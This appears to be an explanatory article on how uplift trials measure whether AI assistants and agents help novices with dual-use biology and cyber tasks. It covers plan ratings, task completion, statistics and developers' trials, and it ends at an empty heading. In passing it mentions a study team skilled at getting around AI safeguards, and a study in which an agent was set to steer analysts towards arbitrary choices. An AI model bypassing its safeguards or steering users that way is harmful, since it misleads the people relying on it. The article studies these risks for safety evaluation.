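# Outcome measures for trials in which novices direct AI agents

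## What an uplift trial measures, and what changes when the AI can act

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers may use the AI, give everyone the same kind of task, and compare the results. The method comes from medicine, where randomised controlled trials are the standard way to test whether a drug works. AI developers and governments use uplift trials largely to find out whether someone without training could use an AI to do something harmful that only specialists could do before. Letting volunteers attempt the harmful act would be dangerous, so the task is often a harmless substitute that requires similar skills.

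Most of these trials gave people a chatbot. Newer systems, called agents, can do the work themselves, which makes it harder to decide what should count as a participant's success. A trial can measure tasks finished, stages reached, or the quality of a written plan, and the same people can score very differently on each.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how organisations use it. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) associates the word with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no people involved. For a trial, uplift is best defined as the difference in performance between people given an AI system and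 comparable people without it. This difference can be zero or negative.

### How a trial is built

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. If volunteers chose their own group, the more motivated and capable might choose the AI, and the comparison would mix the AI's effect with differences between the people. With random assignment and enough volunteers, the groups will be similar in talent, patience and prior knowledge, and even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then attribute a remaining difference in results to the AI, within the limits of chance.

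Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, show what this looks like in practice. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and coding problems, all on a computer. The 47 with science backgrounds went at random into a group with AI or a group without, and typically did one task each. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, switched between AI and no AI from task to task, so that each person served as their own comparison. (That switching followed a fixed alternation, so only the larger cohort was randomised in the strict sense.)

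The people without AI form the control group. In misuse trials they can usually still use the ordinary internet, because the trial is meant to measure what AI adds to what a determined person could already look up. It is hard to keep this group from using AI. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their control participants away from the AI summaries in search results, and they logged every call to the models on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies. One pointed out that patients denied a trial drug probably cannot get it, whereas anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot. Researchers also cannot hide from participants whether they are talking to an AI, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect of it. It is easier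 to hide from the scorers which group each participant was in, and this helps reduce bias in the scoring.

A deeper problem with using a group that has no AI is that fewer and fewer people work that way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers submitted their own tasks and AI was randomly allowed or disallowed on each one. Selection effects, meaning distortions in which people and tasks enter a study, became so severe that METR began to redesign the trial. A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two models. People using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using the older one reached in eight. That comparison is clean, but it measures the benefit of a better AI over a worse one. For misuse, the internet-only group is still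 the natural reference point, even though it has become artificial.

Finally, a trial needs an outcome measure, the rule that turns what happened to a participant into a result. Kelly and colleagues ask whether a measure captures the ability that matters or only a narrow proxy that is easy to score. If it captures only the proxy, AI can raise participants' scores without making them more capable.

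### Three ways to state one result

Suppose 200 novices attempt a task, half of them with AI. Ten of the 100 in the control group succeed, and 30 of the 100 in the AI group. (The numbers are invented.) Researchers can state the uplift in three ways:

| Statement of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 30% − 10% | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 10% | 3 |
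| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | about 3.9 |

The difference is the easiest to picture. For every 100 people given the AI, 20 more succeed than would have without it. The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, so here people with AI succeed three times as often. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event was usually a death or an illness.) The odds ratio first turns each rate into odds, successes divided by failures, and then divides those. Few people think in odds, but papers report odds ratios because common statistical models for yes-or-no results produce them. When success is rare in both groups, the odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree. The gap between them grows as success becomes more common, and for a positive effect the odds ratio is always larger.

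Even a careful reader can mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but the interval they attach to that figure is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracy rates are about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, which gives a risk ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. All three measures describe the same substantial improvement, but it would be wrong to say that novices with AI were right four times as often.

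A ratio also does not show the baseline rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure with AI than with the internet alone. If that is a ratio of rates, it would fit a rise from 2% to 10% as well as one from 15% to 75%, and these would have very different implications for safety. If nobody in the control group succeeds, neither ratio has a finite value, but the difference still does.

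Chance affects all of these figures. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for the 20-point difference runs from about 9 to 31 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about −4 to 44 points, and the trial could not rule out that the AI had no effect. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so many of them could detect only large effects.

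### From advice to action

A chat assistant answers in text and leaves every action to the person. An agent takes actions itself over many steps towards a goal, such as running commands or editing files.

Suppose a woman with no computing background wants a small website where members of her tennis club can book a court. She asks a chat assistant how to make one, and it gives her a sensible list of steps: rent a server, log in to it, install some software, paste in a configuration and point a web address at the machine. She then has to find the right screens, type each command and notice when the output isn't what the instructions led her to expect. The fourth command fails. She copies the error message, or the part that looks important to her, into the chat and tries the suggested fix, but it is meant for another version of the software. Because she has to carry out every step herself, the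 project goes only as far as her understanding and patience allow.

With an agent, a novice writes that she wants a booking site for a tennis club. The agent creates the files, runs the commands, reads the error messages and tries again. It sometimes stops for her approval, for example before it spends money. She still has to state the goal, approve or refuse the agent's requests, and judge the result. Judging is harder than it looks, because the site may load properly and still lose every booking overnight or show members' phone numbers publicly.

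She faced two separate obstacles with the website. The first was knowledge, because she did not know the steps. The second was execution, which means carrying out the steps and fixing what goes wrong. A chat assistant mostly supplies knowledge, with some coaching on execution. For work done on a computer, an agent can supply both knowledge and execution.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 real sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent. Sessions with users rated as novices at the task reached at least partial success 77% of the time, against 91–92% for users rated intermediate or better. A model assigned those ratings by reading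 transcripts, and users picked their own tasks, so the gap suggests but doesn't establish that expertise improves results, even though the researchers compared similar sessions as far as they could.

The importance of execution is clearest in computer security. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent with little guidance solved practice challenges in under an hour each, when nearly everyone who had tried them with 2025 chatbots had failed. The agent ran on newer models than the chatbots did, so the result does not isolate the effect of being able to act, and no novices took part in the agent runs.

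Laboratory work is different because a person still has to handle the equipment. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the chat assistants had often given novices wrong advice, so some apparent failures of execution were failures of knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that a lack of hands-on skill offers much protection, because they think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory technique.

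### What a trial could count

A plan-quality rating measures whether a person can describe the task. The participant writes a plan and experts score it, but nobody carries it out. The tennis organiser would hand in a written plan for setting up her site. Trials published in 2024 relied on such scores, which are comparatively cheap and safe to collect. One worry is that an AI improves the writing as well as the content. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often written as step-by-step lists.

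A partial-progress score records how far the person got. Researchers set checkpoints along the task, such as whether the server is running, whether the page loads on it, whether it also loads on someone else's phone, and whether a booking is still there the next morning. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for using several well-defined measurements of this sort because they reveal more about how AI changes people's behaviour than a single verdict on whether uplift occurred.

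End-to-end completion is a blunt measure of whether the person finished the task. If the task is to build a court-booking site, the person has finished only if a club member can book a court and keep the booking. Researchers have to set that standard before anyone starts, and "the page loads" would be a poor choice.

When the AI can only give advice, these measures agree reasonably well. A novice who got the site running by typing every command has passed the checkpoints and could probably explain, at least roughly, how they did it. With an agent, the measures agree less, because a novice may end up with a working site without being able to name any step that produced it. Something similar happens even to professionals. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension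 test, except when developers used it for explanations rather than handing over the work.

Human judgment of the result, the job that remains, may also be a weaker check than it looks. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with a coding agent that the researchers had set to favour a randomly chosen option. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, and because the choice was random, the option's merits cannot explain the agreement. If experts defer this readily, a novice's belief that the task is done is weak evidence that it is.

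### Why the trials recruit novices

The main reason is that novices far outnumber specialists. Few people now have the expertise to cause great harm, and training takes years. A tool that replaces the training could add many people to that group, and even if only a tiny share of them meant harm, the number of people both able and willing to cause it would grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own results that the pool of people with access to enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. Such results also influence decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own novice trials contributed to the stricter safeguards it placed on its model Claude Opus 4. Help for experts may still matter more, since an expert needs less of it to reach a dangerous result, and novice trials do not settle whether it does.

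Would-be attackers do not sign up for studies, so students and professionals stand in for them. A novice at the task may still have experience with AI. Some of the biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience writing prompts and evaluating language models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

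### What kinds of evidence exist

Most trials with human participants tested chat assistants. These trials include the plan-writing studies of 2024, the study by Zhang and colleagues, the laboratory trial of 2025, and the 157-participant cyber trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). No published randomised trial appears to have given agents to novices and recorded plan quality, stages reached and completion together. The randomised trials that used agents recruited skilled people, such as Anthropic's analysts. Anthropic is running another, which gives researchers access to Claude Code.

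Tests of AI systems on their own are far more common than uplift trials. UK AISI has run them since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of results. These tests establish what a system can do, but not how much it will help a novice. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) recalls, in a post on the laboratory trial, that it was still unclear whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

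Records of what people do with agents outside trials also provide evidence. These include Anthropic's session data and competition results. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a security contest in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. This conflicts with the expectation that agents help beginners most, but the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways too.

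## Expert ratings of written plans

In the first uplift trials on biological misuse, participants wrote down how they would carry out some part of an attack, and experts rated the quality of their plans. Developers were still running such trials in 2026, and there may be no acceptable alternative for the most dangerous tasks.

### From a plan to a number

The organisers start with a prompt, which can be broad or narrow. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave each team a scenario with an attacker's aims, target and resources, and asked for a complete operation plan. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used five separate, narrower tasks, from choosing an idea to releasing a pathogen. A broad prompt is closer to what a real attacker would face, but experts can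 score responses to a narrow one more consistently because it has a known answer. Narrow prompts can also be safer. OpenAI based each task on a different pathogen and process so that one person's five answers would not form a complete plan for a weapon.

Participants then write their plans within a time limit. OpenAI allowed five hours for all five tasks, while RAND gave its teams seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

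Experts need a rubric, a set of written rules for awarding points, to score the results. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote OpenAI's rubrics from an exemplary performance of each task. A participant who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for the later steps in that part of the answer, because in practice the early failure would have stopped them.

Raters should be blinded, so that they do not know which plans came from people with AI. At OpenAI, a blinded expert with a doctorate in virology scored the answers, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. This catches careless errors, but a second expert adds more information by scoring a plan without seeing the first score.

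If a rubric yields several scores, the organisers need a rule for combining them. Mouton and colleagues used separate scores for biological and operational feasibility and combined them by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. They reasoned that an attack needs both, so strength in one should not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team with AI scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The internet-only team with the same scenario scored 4.25 and 3.00, or 3.57 combined. The team with AI trailed by 1.20 points, compared with 0.75 if ordinary averages had been used.

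The last step is to check whether the raters agree. The simple percentage of matching verdicts can mislead because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 plans infeasible, and they give the same verdict on 80 plans. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 68. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.38. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4 on this measure, the average of four raters has about 0.73. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater, so if all four experts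 overrate confident prose, their average will too.

Mouton and colleagues handled disagreement with the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to revise their opinions. Four biology experts and four security experts first scored the plans on their own, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score and then the expert with the highest explained their scores, the others added what they thought was missing, and everyone submitted a final score. The discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, which is more than twice the AI effect the study estimated. Agreement after such a meeting is weak evidence that the scale works, because the experts have heard each other's reasons, so agreement should be tested on the scores from before the meeting.

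### What the score counts

On an overall feasibility scale, an expert gives the whole plan a single score. On the nine-point RAND scale, 1 meant the plan had catastrophic flaws and 9 meant it was flawless. Such a scale suits open-ended plans because nobody can list every good answer in advance, but two experts can both give a plan a 5 for quite different reasons.

OpenAI used separate scores for accuracy and completeness, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether the answer had all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it had the practical details needed to carry them out. With both scores, researchers can see whether the AI supplied steps that people would have missed or mostly filled in detail.

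Other rubrics count the errors that would make a plan fail. Suppose the tennis organiser's plan for her booking site has 19 of 20 steps correct, but the missing step is the one that stores the bookings. She might score 95% on a points rubric even though the site would not work, while a count of fatal errors would expose the problem. The count still depends on somebody having listed the right errors, and it can be too harsh on an unusual method that would work or a flaw that anyone would notice and fix along the way. Automated scoring has similar problems. Anthropic plans to retire a test of DNA design partly because its grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not function.

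### Two trials from 2024

The RAND study used 12 main teams of three. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. Every team had relevant research experience, so these were not teams of novices. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models.

Teams with AI averaged 3.30 on the nine-point scale and teams without it averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. The published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the result is compatible with AI raising scores by as much as 0.8 points.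 One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so teams did not get all the help the models could have given. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, so the trial provided little evidence on whether AI helps people turn a mediocre plan into a workable one.

Three extra teams showed that scores depended heavily on who was on the team. Two teams with AI but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest results of all 15. They were the closest to novices in the study, but there was no similar team without AI for comparison. A team skilled at getting around AI safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, mostly because its members read scientific papers carefully. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Participants' own impressions did not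 reliably match their scores. One of the other 12 teams said the AI had given it the information it needed, but it received the lowest score in that group.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable.

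| Gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, which is a good reason to name a primary outcome in advance. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for concern, but chance could also explain those differences.

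The completeness gain may have arisen because language models write long answers full of relevant detail, whereas people searching the web don't always write down everything they find, even when they think it important. OpenAI said it could not tell whether the AI had made the plans more complete or only longer.

### Developers' trials in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed one such trial at Anthropic and none at the other six, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It left out OpenAI's study from the previous year, so it presumably counted only trials of recent models. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed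 rubric of the key steps. OpenAI's more recent *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for a model specialised in biology, describes benchmarks that were designed with industry experts and test the model itself. It rates the model's biological and chemical capability as "High", one level below "Critical".

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detailed figures on plans that people wrote. In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Anthropic used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each an error that would by itself ruin the procedure.

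| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. They still fell well short of the level Anthropic had chosen in advance as notable, an average below 1.8 critical failures. The best protocol had two, either of which would have made it fail. The table also shows that people with Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or because results vary a lot between groups of ten.

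In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams estimated that the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. No group worked without AI, so these estimates do not measure uplift as a difference between groups.

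The same holds for the expert ratings in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each specialist developed a scenario with the model, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert) and the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median rating for help was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Because each expert worked on their own scenario, Anthropic's figures cannot show whether the chemists had different standards or different experiences.

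Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise for both models, in which biologists worked with AI experts on ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three specialist teams. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Only six teams took part the first time and five the second, so the reversal probably means little. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 card, urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change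 in advance.

### Novices and the AI on its own

The participants in all these trials had some training, and most had a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested novices and largely avoided the problem of rater judgment by using multiple-choice questions with answer keys for five of their eight sets of biology tasks. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

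Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design problem, the task most like writing a plan, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, with no significant difference. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which may have removed the need for the AI's knowledge, and they had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result doesn't show that AI fails to help with plans, because the reading participants are given can substantially change the estimate.

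The study also ran the models without any people.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first two tests, a novice would have done better to copy out the best model's answer. Novices did not know which model was best on a given question, and about half of them expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the AI went with better scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, went the other way, perhaps because back-and-forth with the models helps more on loosely structured problems. (A few participants had also found some of its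 questions posted online.)

### When an agent can write the plan

An agent can research, draft and revise a plan from one instruction, so the participant may contribute only a sentence and a file upload. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, and the trial shows how access to the AI affects the documents people submit. It shows much less about what those people can do, because a tennis organiser, for example, could submit an excellent plan for her website without reading it.

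The Mythos Preview trial suggests that a person may add little to what an agent can do alone. The agent's five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that biologists had written with the same model. If people with doctorates did not clearly improve on the agent's work, novices probably would not either, and the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that they might make it worse. A high rating for a novice with an agent would then mostly reflect the agent's ability, and the organisers could have learned nearly as much by running the agent alone. Ratings are easier to defend if an agent will also carry out the plan, since it may not matter whether the novice understands it, but the trial could then let the agent try and measure what happens.

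As models improve, ratings may also bunch near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect. If the control group already averages 8 out of 10, no AI can raise that average by more than two points. Two plans that both get full marks may differ in ways that the rubric does not cover. There are signs of a ceiling on automated tests, where Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two long virology tasks. When raters count fatal errors, however, plans still have room to improve, as the protocols from the Mythos Preview trial show. How soon ratings reach the ceiling depends a good deal on how demanding the scale is.

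A plan's score can also depend on how it is written. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor on one of those virology tasks, 0.77 against 0.81, because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric. The company did not think that the model had become less capable. Longer answers could presumably raise a less capable model's score. Style can also undermine blinding. Zhang and colleagues found that AI-assisted answers were slightly less clear on average and more often contained step-by-step lists, which an experienced rater may soon learn to recognise. A fixed template and a word limit would reduce both problems.

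Confident errors are hard for raters to catch. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, and that the only way to tell was to recalculate them. A rater with many plans to read and limited time is unlikely to recalculate every figure.

### Why researchers still rate plans

The best argument for rating plans is that a written plan can address the real task, which volunteers could not ethically carry out. A hands-on trial has to use a harmless substitute, as the 2025 laboratory trial did, and researchers then have to assume that the substitute is about as hard as the real task. Volunteers also need no laboratory to write a plan and can finish one in hours or days, so a developer can repeat the trial before a major release.

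Plan trials are cheaper than laboratory trials, but they can still be expensive and carry risks. OpenAI found its study expensive because of payments to participants, software and security. It also limited the number of participants, partly because each one would learn something about making biological threats.

A low rating may also be more informative than a high one. If competent raters find a fatal error, the plan will fail if followed exactly, although someone who notices the error in time might fix it. A high rating doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the plan. Anthropic says of its virus protocol that even a perfect score would leave a large gap between having the document and succeeding in the laboratory, where the procedure is difficult even for experts.

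### Rated ideas that researchers then carried out

Plan ratings are useful only if better-rated plans tend to work better. They are what medicine calls a surrogate outcome, an easier measure that stands in for the one that matters. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is an unusually direct test of this link in computer science. It took research ideas that experts had already rated, 24 from an AI and 19 from human researchers, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers to carry out. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results. Other experts then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

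| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before anyone carried them out, the AI ideas scored clearly higher on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, though the differences could be due to chance. A trial that only rated the written ideas would have reported a significant advantage for AI that did not appear in the finished projects.

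The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they rated the ideas, they often assumed the method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and methods that did no better than simple ones. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

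Ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would work better. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few projects. For the AI ideas, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The final scores were also expert opinions, which adds noise and weakens any correlation.

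These numbers don't carry over directly to biology. Si and colleagues studied new ideas for prompting language models, where nobody knew beforehand what would work, and had skilled researchers carry them out. The virus protocol in Anthropic's trial is already in the scientific literature, so a rubric can draw on steps that are known to work, and its scores should predict results better than guesses about untested ideas. Plans for new kinds of attack are more like the research ideas, since raters have no successful example to compare them with. Researchers also can't safely test these plans by carrying them out.

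## Completing the whole task

A trial that counts finished tasks does not depend on anyone's guess about whether a plan would work, because the participants try to carry it out. Each person's result is a yes or a no, so someone who gets nine-tenths of the way counts the same as someone who never started. (Checkpoint scores are one answer to that problem.)

A yes-or-no measure of completion is easier to explain than a rating out of ten, but it is less objective than it looks because the result depends on several rules that researchers choose. Some of those rules matter much more with an agent than with a chat assistant. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to register their scoring criteria before collecting data. If researchers have to change a criterion midway, they should report both the original and the revised analysis.

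### What counts as finished

Researchers first need to define the end state, meaning what must be true when the task is done. Computer security has a convenient convention for this, the capture-the-flag challenge. Organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, on a practice system, and participants submit it to show that they have broken in.

Most tasks have no flag to prove completion, so whether a team passes depends on how the end state is defined. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little experience of robots were randomly assigned to two teams, one with Claude and one without, and spent a day trying to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. By the end, the Claude team's robot could find the ball on its own, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back, so the team failed the last task. It would have passed if the end state had been "the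 robot reaches the ball".

The standard must also cover quality. The team without Claude took less time to write its program for steering the robot, but its driver had only occasional still images to steer by, while the other team's driver had live video. Recording only that both teams succeeded would leave out that difference.

The starting state needs as much care as the end state, so organisers should restore every system to its original condition between participants. Otherwise, a participant could inherit an earlier participant's progress and have an easier task. When Sperisen and colleagues tested agents on security challenges, they saw one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money.

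### Attempts and computing budget

Agents don't succeed every time, so a trial's completion rate depends on how many attempts the protocol allows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts and 83% in five.

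*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes participants with little expertise who repeatedly regenerated an agent's output, hoping for a better answer, because each retry took almost no effort. Retrying works best when participants can tell whether they have succeeded. A capture-the-flag platform rejects a wrong flag, so the participant knows to carry on, whereas the tennis organiser may not learn that her site loses bookings until members complain. The protocol should therefore fix the number of submissions and the amount of feedback on each.

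The computing budget limits how long the agent can work. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its test suites. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably have kept improving with more. A novice trial with a small budget could therefore record a failure on a task that the agent would have completed with a few dollars' worth of extra tokens.

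### The time limit

Whether a team completes the whole task can depend heavily on the time limit, as the two *Project Fetch* teams show. Both completed the same four programming tasks, but the team without Claude took 361 minutes in total and the team with Claude took 181. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave these tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent, and it finished in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task.

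| Time allowed for the four tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Not finished | Not finished | Finished |
| 4 hours | Not finished | Finished | Finished |
| 7 hours | Finished | Finished | Finished |

With a two-hour limit, neither human team would have finished. With four hours, only the team with Claude would have finished, and with seven, both would have. One team of four in each group is far too few to estimate an effect, but even in large trials, the measured effect on completion depends on the time limit whenever AI makes people faster. The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint after it had struggled for some time because it had ruled out the easiest way to connect to the robot. Without the hint, that team might not have finished, so the protocol also needs a rule about help from the organisers.

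The right time limit for a misuse trial is hard to determine. A real attacker can keep going for months, and no trial can pay volunteers to do that. A trial with a short limit partly measures speed, and some people in the control group who run out of time would have finished eventually. A partial solution is to allow a long time and record progress along the way. Zhang and colleagues gave their biology novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and recorded their best guesses at intervals, which lets researchers see how the comparison between groups changes with the time allowed.

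### People who give up

Some participants will leave before the end, and how researchers count them can change the result. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 20 in each finish the task. In the control group 30 people quit in frustration, while in the AI group only five do. If the researchers count everyone, completion is 20% in both groups. If they count only the people who stayed, completion is 29% in the control group (20 of 70) and 21% in the AI group (20 of 95), so AI seems to have lowered the completion rate.

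Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis. It keeps all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they left early or never opened the AI. People who quit then count as failures, which makes sense for misuse, because an attacker who gives up has not carried out an attack. Researchers can still report how many people left and why, and check whether the result holds without them.

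Competitions rarely count this way. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams with AI agents registered for NeuroGrid, the security contest that IT Brief New Zealand covered. The analysis excludes the 28% of human-only teams and 23% of teams with agents that never attempted a challenge. Among the rest, teams that had chosen to use agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams.

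### RAND's trial with chat assistants

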